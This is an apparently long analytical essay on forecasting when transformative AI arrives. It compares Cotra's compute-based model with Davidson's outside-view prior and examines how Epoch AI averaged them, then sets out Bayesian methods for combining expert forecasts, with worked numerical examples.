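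The retrospective reports that Cotra expected computation, adjusted for algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. (Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.6, so she may have underestimated growth by more than this.) It also reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

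The correction's effect on Cotra's own dates depends on the ceilings. The table repeats the simple calculation above with computation growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold a year. Spending still stops growing at 1% of GDP.

| Median requirement | Cotra's rates | Observed rates, her ceilings on algorithms kept | Observed rates, no ceiling on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | about 2035 | about 2029 | about 2027 |
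| Medium horizon | about 2044 | about 2044 | about 2030 |

With the ceilings in place, faster growth brings forward the date for the smaller training requirement but barely changes the date for the larger one, because spending and algorithms reach their limits by about 2031 and only cheaper hardware can close the rest of the gap. Alexander judged that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model very close to current expectations, but this holds only if the correction raises the ceiling as well as the growth rate. The ceilings do look too low, since algorithms that tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 would have used up the 100-fold allowance by 2024.

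Astral Codex Ten also argues that experience has narrowed the range of plausible horizons. AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, so AGI must need a horizon longer than seconds, and few human projects require years of unbroken work. This changes the forecast little, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same dates as the full mixture.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

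Cotra shortened her forecast well before these data were available. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median from 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce the rest. Such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted.

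Cotra's new figures imply a yearly probability of TAI of almost 4% from 2036 to 2040 and 1% in the 2040s. A reader called the drop surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that the spending boom could not continue for long without producing TAI, and that the yearly probability would fall once inputs grew more slowly.

Another exchange under the post showed that the discovery of a more efficient training recipe can make Cotra's forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that developers had been training language models on too little data for their size. Cotra sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so needing more data for that size raises her training requirement and moves her date for TAI later. A commenter objected that a more efficient recipe should only ever bring the date forward, because developers can still use the old one. The objection is sound if the aim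 is a given level of performance, and Cotra's result follows only if the size of the brain is the right target.

### Do brain comparisons bear on the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He expected the first AGI to come from a method nobody had yet found, and thought Cotra's parameters might not apply to it. He compared her to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines between 2010 and 2020. He also noted that her median forecast was 30 years after her report, and that AI is said always to be forecast 30 years away.

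Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He argues that training an enormous model by brute force is one way to get TAI, and that by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper one. The date when such training becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound on when TAI arrives, whichever method is used. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he added that Moravec's forecast looked impressive for one made decades ahead, and that people who had used Cotra's report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40.

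Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds, objecting that a method gives an upper bound only if it works. He suspected that a scaled-up language model would level off not far above GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. But according to Astral Codex Ten, progress has mostly followed the scaling trends, without the change of paradigm he expected. It credits him with being right that AGI would probably come before 2050, since either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find new ones.

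According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra saw reasons to treat the single large training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on a central estimate. If the model's dates are instead upper bounds, its 47% probability of arrival by 2050 is a minimum, and a forecaster who treats it as a best guess and averages it with Davidson's 11% will put too little probability on early arrival.

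## What happens when the two forecasts are averaged?

Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) takes a weighted average of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and those of three other models. Epoch asked eight staff members how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". It rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people to get each model's weight. Cotra's compute model got 0.50 and Davidson's prior got 0.28. Epoch published enough of the working for a reader to check the result.

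Each forecast gave probabilities for only a few years, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each one. They used the gamma distribution, which has one parameter for the curve's shape and another for how far it stretches over time. For every year, they multiplied the probability from each of the five curves by that model's weight and added the results.

The average gives an 8% probability of arrival by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2032, 50% in 2089 and 90% in 3022. It rises much more slowly after 2100, taking more than nine centuries to go from 54% to 90%.

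Multiplying the published figures by the weights shows where this shape comes from. Each entry below is the number of percentage points a model adds to the total.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute model | 0.50 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 39.0 |
| Davidson's semi-informative prior | 0.28 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
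| Brain scanning | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 6.3 | 28.9 | 51.1 |

Cotra's compute model supplies about four-fifths of the average's probability that advanced AI arrives by 2050. The average puts 49% on arrival after 2100 or never. About 38 percentage points of that come from the three outside-view models and 11 from Cotra's.

### Why the published average differs from the weighted sum

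The sums in the table round to 6%, 29% and 51%, while Epoch AI published 8%, 27% and 54%. The published 8% for 2030 looks especially odd because it equals Cotra's forecast, the highest of the five for that year. A weighted average must be lower than the highest forecast if any lower forecast has weight.

The fitted curves explain nearly all of the difference. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. Cotra's forecast has three (8%, 47% and 78%). A rough least-squares fit, with the curve starting from zero in 2022, gives about 12%, 43% and 81% instead. Putting those figures in her row and leaving the other four rows unchanged gives a total of about 8%, 27% and 53%, within a point of the published average at all three dates.

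Adamczewski found that the gamma curves earlier analysts had fitted to a large survey of AI researchers matched some respondents' answers very poorly. But replacing them with curves that matched every answer barely changed the combined result. A bad fit affects Epoch AI's average more because a single curve has half of the weight. The distortion is still small compared with the differences between the models' forecasts. It moves the 2050 figure by two points and the median by a few years, since the unfitted sums would put the median in the 2090s.

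The effect on the far tail is larger because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the fitting treats any chance that AGI never arrives as a chance that it arrives later. If Cotra's 10% chance that none of her anchors is enough and Davidson's initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible both meant "never", they would contribute about 8 points to the average (0.50 × 10 + 0.28 × 10), and the total could not rise above 92%. The 90% mark would then come far later than 3022. That year is best understood as a sign that the tail is very long, not as an estimate, and Epoch AI itself warned that the extrapolation is partly subjective.

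### How much the weights matter

The eight respondents disagreed considerably about the weights. Respondent 3 gave Cotra's model 0.83 and Davidson's 0.08, while Respondent 5 gave them 0.14 and 0.43. Epoch AI said that some of its team weighted inside and outside views equally and the rest preferred inside views. Respondent 5 fits neither group, because they gave 79% of the weight to the three outside-view models.

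The effect is easiest to see with the two main models alone, rescaling their weights to total 1.

| Whose weights | Cotra | Davidson | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 8% | 44% | 73% |
| Staff average | 0.64 | 0.36 | 7% | 34% | 57% |
| Respondent 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6% | 20% | 34% |

The averaged probability of advanced AI by 2050 is 11% with all the weight on Davidson's model and 47% with all of it on Cotra's. Each tenth of the weight moved from Davidson to Cotra adds 3.6 percentage points by 2050 and 5.8 by 2100, but only 0.2 by 2030. With all five models included, Respondent 3's probability for 2050 is about 41% and Respondent 5's is about 16%.

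Two colleagues who read the same reports gave probabilities for 2050 that differ by more than a factor of two, and neither matches the staff average of 34%. Epoch AI thought the choice of combining rule mattered even more than the weights. For forecasts by people, which already reflect everything the forecasters know, it used a different rule, the geometric mean of odds.

### The argument for a weighted sum

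Epoch AI did not choose the linear average merely for convenience. Its argument is that each model starts from different assumptions, so the probability of TAI by a given date can be broken down as follows, where A₁ stands for the assumptions of the first model, A₂ for those of the second, and so on:

P(TAI) = P(A₁) × P(TAI | A₁) + P(A₂) × P(TAI | A₂) + … + P(A₅) × P(TAI | A₅)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each staff weight serves as the probability that a model's assumptions hold, and each model's output serves as the probability of TAI if they do.

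The formula is a standard rule of probability. Suppose a passenger doesn't know whether her train will take the coast line or the inland line, but thinks the coast line is 70% likely. She has a 90% chance of arriving by noon if it takes the coast line and a 40% chance if it takes the inland line. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%. The formula works here because the train must take exactly one of the two lines.

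For the five models, the argument needs four things to be true:

- No two models' assumptions can hold together.
- At least one model's assumptions must hold.
- The weights are the forecaster's real probabilities for the assumptions.
- Each model's output is what the forecaster would believe, given everything else she knows, if she learned that its assumptions were true.

### Does the list cover the possibilities?

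Rescaling the weights to total 1 leaves out the chance that none of the listed models is accurate. A forecaster considering only the two main models might think Cotra's is 30% likely to be essentially accurate and Davidson's 20% likely, leaving a 50% chance that neither is. Rescaling gives her weights of 60% and 40%, and a probability of TAI by 2050 of about 33%, as if one of the two models had to be accurate.

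Statisticians call a problem "M-closed" if the true model is among the candidates, and "M-open" if every candidate may be wrong. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that weighting models by their probability of being true is appropriate in the closed case. In the open case, as data accumulate, this method eventually puts all the weight on whichever wrong model is closest to the truth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes scientific discovery as generally open, because the available models are provisional approximations. It recommends checking repeatedly whether any of the models is adequate, since preferring one to the others doesn't show that it is adequate.

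A forecaster might accept that all five models are wrong and average them anyway. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the main objection is logical, since it is strange to assign a probability of being true to a model one knows is false. It also quotes the statistician Edward George's reply that a mixture of models can approximate the truth better than any single model in it, even when none of them is true.

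This reply treats the weights as proportions in a blend rather than probabilities that a model is true, so somebody has to justify them by showing that the blend predicts well. Minka (2002) makes the same distinction in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, where he calls the usual Bayesian average "soft model selection", a way of expressing doubt about which model is right. A commenter on the forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes work by Monteith and colleagues (2011), who averaged over combinations of models instead of single models and got better predictions in their tests.

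Tuning the weights in a blend of forecasts requires many past outcomes. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can tune a blend of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts this way. Epoch AI's weights therefore have to be read as probabilities that each forecast's assumptions hold.

### Can two of the models be right at once?

The models being averaged may not be mutually exclusive, as Epoch AI's brain-scanning model shows. Commenting on a forum copy of the review, posted by Sevilla (2023) as *Literature review of TAI timelines*, Daniel Eth pointed out that some of the models describe different paths to TAI and doubted that a linear average made sense for them. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, including the outside-view ones, already implicitly allow for brain emulation. Eth maintained that it is basically a separate path.

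If Eth is right, averaging the forecasts is a mistake. Two separate paths give TAI two chances to arrive, so TAI should be more likely by any date than with either path alone. Cotra's model gives 47% by 2050 and the brain-scanning model gives 25%. If the paths were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by then would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%, but any average of the two must fall between 25% and 47%. Sevilla's reply doesn't show that the models are mutually exclusive, because a model that already includes brain emulation overlaps with the brain-scanning model.

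To make this pair mutually exclusive, Epoch AI suggests treating the brain-scanning dates as an upper bound that applies if machine learning fails or progresses very slowly, though it notes that progress in the two fields is probably not independent. This changes the numbers little, since the model has only 3% of the weight.

The same problem matters far more for Cotra and Davidson, who together have 78% of the weight. Davidson leaves out estimates of how much computation AGI needs, but he doesn't reject them. Someone could agree with him that the history of ambitious research programmes supports about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, and with Cotra that the evidence about brains and computer prices supports about 47%. The two figures are compatible because they describe what to believe before and after looking at that evidence.

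For example, suppose it rains on 20% of October days in some town, and a weather model that uses today's radar gives an 80% chance of rain. Both the town's records and the model can be accurate. A resident who trusts both should expect an 80% chance of rain, because the model has already used better information than the records contain. If she averages them equally and gets 50%, she discards most of the information from the radar.

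The last item on the list is also a problem for Davidson's figure. Even if a forecaster learned that Davidson's reference classes and trial definitions were sound, that alone would not justify believing 11% for 2050, because the forecaster also knows things about AI that Davidson deliberately left out. Epoch AI came close to acknowledging this when it described all five models, including Cotra's, as roughly "prior-forming" and the forecasts by people as "posterior-forming". It added that the weights don't necessarily reflect anyone's all-things-considered view. When Epoch AI combined the forecasts by people, it got 57% by 2050, about twice the 27% from the models. It took this gap as a sign that the people were using information that none of the models included.

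### The prior as a fallback

The resident in the rain example would have a good reason to average if she suspected that the weather model was broken. If she puts the chance of that at 25%, and would then have only the town's records to go on, her probability of rain should be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. This is the same arithmetic as a linear average, but the 25% weight is the chance that the weather model has failed and doesn't measure the accuracy of the town's records.

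A paper on catastrophic risks gives this idea a general form. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Writing X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

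In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They note that the correction is trivial when the original estimate is moderate and the argument is very reliable. Cotra's 47% is a moderate estimate, but the chance that a forecast decades ahead rests on a flawed argument is surely tens of percent, far higher than the one in a thousand in the example, so the correction here is large.

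For AGI, suppose the compute model gives the probability if it is sound enough to rely on, and Davidson's prior gives the probability if it is not. The model must be either sound or not, and it can't be both, so the two conditions that were hardest for Epoch AI's argument to meet hold automatically. With a 64% chance that the compute model is sound, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.64 × 47% + 0.36 × 11%, or 34%, the same as the staff average for the two models. This seems to be the best defence of averaging, and under this interpretation the average is a special case of a Bayesian update.

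However, it supports a different calculation from the one Epoch AI's staff carried out. Under this calculation, the forecaster who thought Cotra's model 30% likely to be accurate should give it a weight of 30% and the prior the other 70%. Her probability of TAI by 2050 becomes about 22%, down from the 33% she got by rescaling. Her confidence in Davidson's assumptions no longer directly affects the result. We can't tell from the staff's published weights which figure would be right for them, because rescaling removed the information about how likely they thought it was that every model was wrong.

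To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. For Cotra's forecast, the theory is that we can learn something from brains about how much computation TAI needs. The model includes her six anchors and her projections of prices, spending and algorithms. With invented chances of 70% for the theory, 80% for the model if the theory is adequate, and 98% for the calculations, P(A) is about 55% and the probability of TAI by 2050 is 31%.

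A theory or model can be adequate without being strictly correct, and whether it is adequate depends on the question. A climate model might predict global temperature well enough but be useless for one region. Similarly, an error that moves Cotra's dates by ten years could ruin her forecast for 2036 while barely affecting the one for 2100. Averaging the two forecasts with a single weight for all dates ignores this difference.

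A forecaster still needs the fallback even though Cotra gives a 10% chance that none of her anchors is enough. That 10% covers one possible error that she foresaw, and as Ord and colleagues observe, no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. But the 10% and the fallback both add probability to late dates, so a forecaster who uses both should lower her estimate of P(not A) if it partly reflected the worry that no anchor would be enough.

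The other outside-view models can also be part of the fallback. They are compatible with Davidson's prior and with one another, since all are ways to forecast without a detailed account of the technology. Averaging the three with Epoch AI's weights gives about 10% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, almost the same as Davidson's prior alone.

### Is Davidson's figure the right fallback?

The weakest part of this argument is P(X | not A). Learning that the compute model is wrong is evidence about the date, and what it implies depends on how the model is wrong.

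Cotra's compute model might put transformative AI (TAI) too early, because TAI may need data, training environments or ideas that more compute can't supply. In that case, Davidson's 11% for 2050 is a reasonable fallback. But researchers might instead find a method that needs much less compute than copying the scale of the brain. TAI should then come earlier than Cotra predicted, and falling back on Davidson's much lower figure would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

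This example assumes a 36% chance that the compute model is wrong, split equally between being too optimistic and too cautious. It uses Davidson's 11% for 2050 in the first case and an invented 70% in the second. The combined forecast is 0.64 × 47% + 0.18 × 11% + 0.18 × 70%, or about 45%, compared with 34% from the simple fallback. The possibility that the model is too cautious is hard to dismiss, because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected and Karnofsky argues that her dates are better understood as a soft upper bound.

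So the fallback argument supports averaging only for someone who thinks that, if the compute model fails, she would know little more than the record of past research programmes. Some forecasters do seem to reason roughly like this. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander leaves some probability for dates after 2045, partly because of "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly to leave room for the outside view, because some smart people seem to think such dates are possible. He uses the outside view for the probability that his own account of AI leaves over, rather than averaging the two equally.

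### A mixture with most of the weight on outside views

Ben Snodin, who describes himself as a non-expert, built a personal forecast that gives 80% of the weight to an outside view and 20% to an inside view. After about 40 hours of work, he put the probability of TAI at 5% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. He put AGI at 7%, 25% and 43% for the same years.

His outside view of TAI is itself a weighted average with six parts:

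- 30% on Davidson's framework, using only the reference class closest to TAI
- 20% on Davidson's framework with Davidson's own numbers
- 20% on Cotra's framework with her own numbers
- 10% on surveys of AI researchers from 2016
- 10% on people who expect TAI soon
- 10% on people who expect it late

Snodin counts Cotra's inside-view forecast as part of his outside view because it is somebody else's. His inside view also includes his own, more cautious version of her framework. Multiplying the weights gives the two versions of Davidson's framework 40% of the total and the two versions of Cotra's about 19%. That is roughly two to one in Davidson's favour, much less lopsided than 80 to 20 suggests.

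He also adjusted part of the forecast by judgement to correct for biases. He delayed the inside view by three years and raised its probabilities by a tenth, and he delayed half of the outside view by seven years.

Snodin's inside view gave a lower probability than his outside view, the reverse of the pattern in Epoch AI's review. It put the chance of TAI by 2100 at only about 20%, which pulled the combined forecast down. The figure was low mainly because he gave a 57% chance that AGI would not amount to TAI, which commenters on his forecast found much too high. He acknowledged that the split between inside and outside views was fairly arbitrary and that the result depended heavily on it.

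Epoch AI's argument doesn't justify this mixture, and Snodin didn't claim that it did. Researchers answering a survey may have Cotra's kind of evidence in mind, and people who expect TAI soon may have read her report, so the sources he averages are not rival assumptions of which exactly one is true. His weights show how much he trusts each source, which is sensible to record but gives no particular reason to combine their forecasts linearly.

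## What does it take to treat the outside view as a prior and update it?

Davidson meant readers to update his distribution, and one of his appendices discusses evidence that might lead them to. AI systems in 2021 were well short of AGI, which should lower the probability for the next few years. How much it should fall depends on how wide the gap is, how quickly and steadily AI systems are improving, and how sure the forecaster is of these judgments. Surveys of AI researchers should raise the probability for the coming decades, by an amount that depends on how much the forecaster trusts them. Economic evidence could move the probability either way. American income per head has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which should lower it, but several models of the much longer record of world output predict faster growth this century.

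He comments only briefly on Cotra's report, writing that her probabilities for the coming decades are "slightly higher" than his and that a reader who finds her convincing should move towards them.

"Slightly" understates the gap between Davidson's 11% and Cotra's 47% for AGI by 2050, and "towards" doesn't specify how far to move. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, but only if the forecaster has a likelihood ratio. A forecaster who moves from 11% to 47% raises her odds from 0.12 to 0.89, so she must think Cotra's evidence is about seven times as probable if AGI arrives by 2050 as it is if AGI arrives later or never. If she stops at 30%, her ratio is about 3.5. Any update implies such a ratio, and Davidson offers no way to choose one.

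### One forecast, three different updates

The compute model's forecast doesn't contain the likelihood ratio either. Suppose that 70% of the paintings a dealer sells are genuine. A museum sends one of them to a laboratory, which analyses the pigments and reports a 70% chance that the painting is genuine. The museum can't use that number until it knows what probability the laboratory assigned before testing.

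| Laboratory's starting probability | What the pigments showed | Museum's probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Favoured genuine, 2.3 to 1 | 84% |
| 70% | Nothing either way | 70% |
| 90% | Favoured forgery, 3.9 to 1 | 38% |

If the laboratory started from even odds, the pigments raised its estimate to 70%. They are evidence that the painting is genuine, and the museum can go above the 70% it got from the dealer's record. If the laboratory started from the dealer's record, the pigments made no difference, and the museum should stay at 70%. If it started from 90% because most of its clients send it genuine paintings, the pigments are evidence against this one, and the museum should go below 70%. Averaging the laboratory's figure with the dealer's gives 70% in all three cases, which is right only in the second.

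The laboratory's starting probability is its reference prior. A compute model also has a reference prior, which is the belief about arrival dates that its author built into it before adding evidence about computation.

### The update formula

Neither Davidson nor Cotra gives a rule for this update. The formula below is an original derivation from Bayes' rule, and a reader who disagrees with one of its assumptions can reject it.

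The update divides the future into periods, for example 2021–2030, 2031–2050, 2051–2100, and after 2100 or never. For each period, p is the outside-view prior, M is the compute model's forecast, and q is the model's reference prior. The chance that the model is sound is r.

If the model is sound, M is what Bayes' rule gives someone who starts from q and then sees the model's evidence. She multiplies q by the likelihood of the evidence, L, and divides by a constant K that makes the total equal 1:

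M = q × L / K

Rearranging gives L = K × M/q. If the forecast for some period is three times the reference prior, the evidence favours that period by a factor of three.

If the model is unsound, suppose that its evidence would have been equally probable whatever the arrival date. Its likelihood is then the same for every period, and we can set it to K. The forecaster doesn't know which case she is in, so her overall likelihood is r × K × M/q + (1 − r) × K. The K cancels when she rescales, which leaves:

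posterior ∝ p × (r × M/q + 1 − r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so she still has to rescale the results.

The derivation needs four assumptions:

- If the model is sound, M is the correct conclusion for someone who starts from q.
- If the model is unsound, its output carries no information about the date.
- The chance r is the same for every arrival date, and someone who starts from q would find the output equally surprising whether or not the model is sound. (This is why both likelihoods can use the same K.)
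- The model's evidence is separate from the information behind p. Davidson and Cotra both count the failure to build AGI by 2020, so they break this assumption to some extent.

In the museum's case, suppose the laboratory started from even odds but has a 20% chance of having contaminated the sample, so r is 0.8:

- genuine: 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.7/0.5 + 0.2) = 0.924
- forgery: 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.3/0.5 + 0.2) = 0.204

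Dividing by the total of 1.128 gives 82% for genuine, slightly below the 84% from a laboratory that never makes mistakes.

The same calculation changes the museum's trust in the laboratory. Because the pigments agreed with the dealer's record, the chance that the test was sound rises from 80% to 82%. If the laboratory had reported only a 10% chance that the painting was genuine, the chance that the test was sound would have fallen to 73%. In the same way, a compute model loses some credibility when its evidence favours dates that the prior makes improbable, and the forecaster doesn't have to adjust r by hand.

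### Special cases

| Setting | The formula reduces to | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | p | The forecaster gives the model no credence |
| M = q | p | The evidence left the model's starting belief unchanged, so it leaves hers unchanged |
| q = p | r × M + (1 − r) × p | A linear average with weight r on the model |
| q = p and r = 1 | M | The model's forecast replaces the prior |
| q flat and r = 1 | p × M, rescaled | The forecaster multiplies the two forecasts |

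When q = p, the prior cancels in the first term, since p × r × M/p = r × M. The results already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. This is the fallback calculation that gave the best defence of averaging. Epoch AI's average, reduced to two models, is therefore the correct update for a forecaster who thinks Cotra started from Davidson's distribution before considering the evidence from brains, and who weights Cotra's model by the chance that it is sound.

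If that forecaster is also certain that the model is sound, she should drop the prior entirely, because M already includes the base rate and multiplying by it again would count it twice.

The formula differs most clearly from averaging when M = q. If Cotra's evidence about brains and prices had left her dates exactly where they started, nobody should change their forecast because of it, but averaging would still move their forecast towards hers.

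### Nobody wrote down the reference prior

Cotra never states what she believed about when advanced AI would arrive before she made her six comparisons. Her weights on the anchors are judgements, and they may already include some sense of how long ambitious technologies take to develop. Forecasters who use the formula therefore have to reconstruct q, and their answers depend heavily on how they do it.

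A forecaster might spread the prior q evenly over years, but she has to choose an end year. If q covers the 1,000 years from 2021, the three decades to 2050 get 3% of the probability. Cotra's 47% is about 16 times that, which looks like overwhelming evidence for an early date. If q ends in 2100, the same three decades get 37.5%, and Cotra's figure is only 1.25 times as large. But this q assigns zero probability to dates after 2100, where Cotra puts 22%. No evidence can raise a probability from zero, so Cotra's forecast can't have started from this q.

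Or she might spread q evenly over orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computation. There are 17 of them between 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹. On Cotra's projections, affordable computation adjusted for better algorithms covers about eight of these in two decades, so those two decades would get about 47% of q before any comparison with a brain. Much of the probability that the compute model gives to the next few decades would come from its fast-growing inputs and the choice to spread probability evenly over powers of ten, and little from the biology.

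None of these choices is compelling enough to settle the matter, so a forecaster should try several and see how far her answer moves.

### Treating a forecast as data

The museum's problem is an old one in statistics. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, describes the Bayesian approach, in which the person who receives an expert's probability treats it as experimental evidence, like an instrument reading, although she doesn't know what the expert observed. She assumes that the expert reports honestly, whereas game theorists study experts who may gain from misleading her. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this Bayesian procedure "supra Bayesian" and contrasts it with the linear average. The standard review of the wider field is *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986).

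Peter Morris worked out much of the framework in the 1970s. His *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) proves that someone who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity, such as a date, should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own prior and rescale the result. This rule is the special case in the last row of the table, where the reference prior is flat and trust is complete.

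*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) objects that Morris's rule gives the decision-maker no way to express how much her assessment and the expert's depend on each other. Morris wanted to spare her from specifying a complicated likelihood, but according to the paper, she has to specify one anyway to calibrate the expert properly. The objection applies fully here, because Cotra and Davidson were colleagues who read each other's work and used some of the same data on algorithms.

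One way to specify the likelihood is to model how the expert's stated probabilities are distributed. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes models by French and Lindley in which the logarithm of the expert's odds follows a bell curve. In a simple version, the curve centres on some value when the event is true and on the negative of that value when it is false, with the same width in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then the expert's stated odds raised to a power. A power of 1 uses the expert's odds as stated, and a power of 0.5 suits an overconfident expert. With a power of 0.5 and even starting odds, the laboratory's 70% would raise the museum's probability from 70% to 78%, compared with 84% for a power of 1.

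Choosing that power, or r, would be routine if the expert had a track record. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) applies Morris's framework to forensic experts, whose results in validation tests can help a court decide how much weight to give their opinions. It notes that once someone has fully specified her initial uncertainty, the update is only a computation. For AGI, specifying that uncertainty is the hard part. Cotra's projections of spending and prices have a short track record, but nobody has one for forecasting the arrival of AGI, so r has to come from judgement.

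A forecaster can also update without specifying a full likelihood. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) show that a linear average of the forecaster's own prior and the experts' figures is an application of Bayes' theorem when she has specified only what she expects the experts' figures to be on average and her rule for the posterior meets a consistency condition.

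The case of one expert shows why this is plausible. Suppose a forecaster at 11% expects compute models, on average, to give 11% as well. If she expected reading one to raise her probability, she should have raised it already. So the weights on her figure and the model's must add up to 1, and her updated probability lies a fixed fraction of the way between them. Davidson's "towards" can therefore be justified in Bayesian terms, though this doesn't determine the fraction.

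Her expectation matters as much as the fraction. If she had expected compute models to give about 40% by 2050, Cotra's 47% should move her only a little, because only the extra seven points are new information.

### Bayesian melding

Scientists who use simulations can face a similar conflict. Running a simulation turns their beliefs about its inputs into an implied belief about its output. They often also have a direct belief about the output, and the two may disagree. In a compute model, the output is the date when advanced AI arrives, and Davidson's prior is a direct belief about that date.

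Bayesian melding merges the two beliefs about the output before any further evidence comes in. An earlier method gave different answers depending on how the scientist expressed the same quantities, and melding avoids this by using a logarithmic average. For each possible output, it raises the two probabilities to powers that add up to 1, multiplies them and rescales. With equal powers and only two outcomes, this equals the geometric mean of odds, which Epoch AI used to combine people's forecasts. For arrival by 2050, 11% and 47% give 25%, compared with 29% from an equal linear average. Splitting the dates into the four periods above gives 26%, so the result depends slightly on how finely the forecaster divides the future.

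Melding and Morris's rule differ most when the two sources agree. If the dealer's record and the laboratory both give 70%, melding gives 70%, while Morris's rule multiplies their odds and gives 84%. Morris's rule is appropriate when the sources are separate bodies of evidence, and melding when they describe the same knowledge.

Melding also revises the forecaster's beliefs about the model's inputs. If merging makes early dates less probable, she must also lower the probability of the input combinations that produce them, such as a low compute requirement with fast growth in spending. She can then check whether she believes the revised input probabilities. Neither a linear average nor the update formula provides this check.

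### Updating the requirement instead of the date

A forecaster can avoid reconstructing q by applying Bayes' rule to the compute requirement and then working out the dates. The likelihood that past training runs would fail to produce AGI, for a given compute requirement, is fairly obvious, because if AGI needed less compute than developers have already used, somebody would probably have built it.

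Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP with current algorithms, and assigns 5% probability to each of those 20 orders of magnitude. Assume the largest training run so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure slightly above what the growth rate since 2020 implies for 2026. If no run of that size has produced AGI, she can rule out everything below it, which is about 5.7 orders of magnitude and 28% of the probability. Spreading the full probability evenly over the remaining 14.3 orders gives each about 7%.

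Further failures would raise the chance for the next order of magnitude, to 7.5% after one more failed order and about 11% after five. This is because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining orders below the upper limit. In Davidson's formula, which has no such limit, each failure lowers the chance.

Davidson tried spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computation, assuming that AGI would probably exist by the time a training run used as much computation as evolution did. With heavy spending on training, this gave 28% for AGI by 2036, or 22% if he started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Both are far above his central estimate of 8%. He warns that an even spread makes sense only with a real end-point, since an arbitrary one makes the probability of each step arbitrary too. If the end-point in the example were 10³⁵ FLOP, each order of magnitude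 would get 12% instead of 7%.

The annual probability that these figures imply for the arrival of advanced AI depends on how fast compute grows. At Cotra's projected rates, compute adjusted for algorithmic progress grows about 2.6-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, which gives an initial probability of about 3% a year. At the 10.7-fold annual growth reported for 2020 to 2025, or just over one order of magnitude, the initial probability is about 7% a year.

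This calculation gives no probability to requirements above 10⁴¹ FLOP or to AGI being impossible. It also assumes that developers with enough computation would build AGI, though they might still lack the right data or training methods. A forecaster can relax that assumption by giving, say, a 50% chance that developers would have failed to build AGI even with enough computation. About 17% of her probability then remains on requirements that developers can already meet, and each further order of magnitude gets just under 6%.

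The largest omission is the outside view. To include it, she would have to choose a starting distribution over FLOP that matches the historical record, as Davidson tries to do by counting increases in computation as trials.

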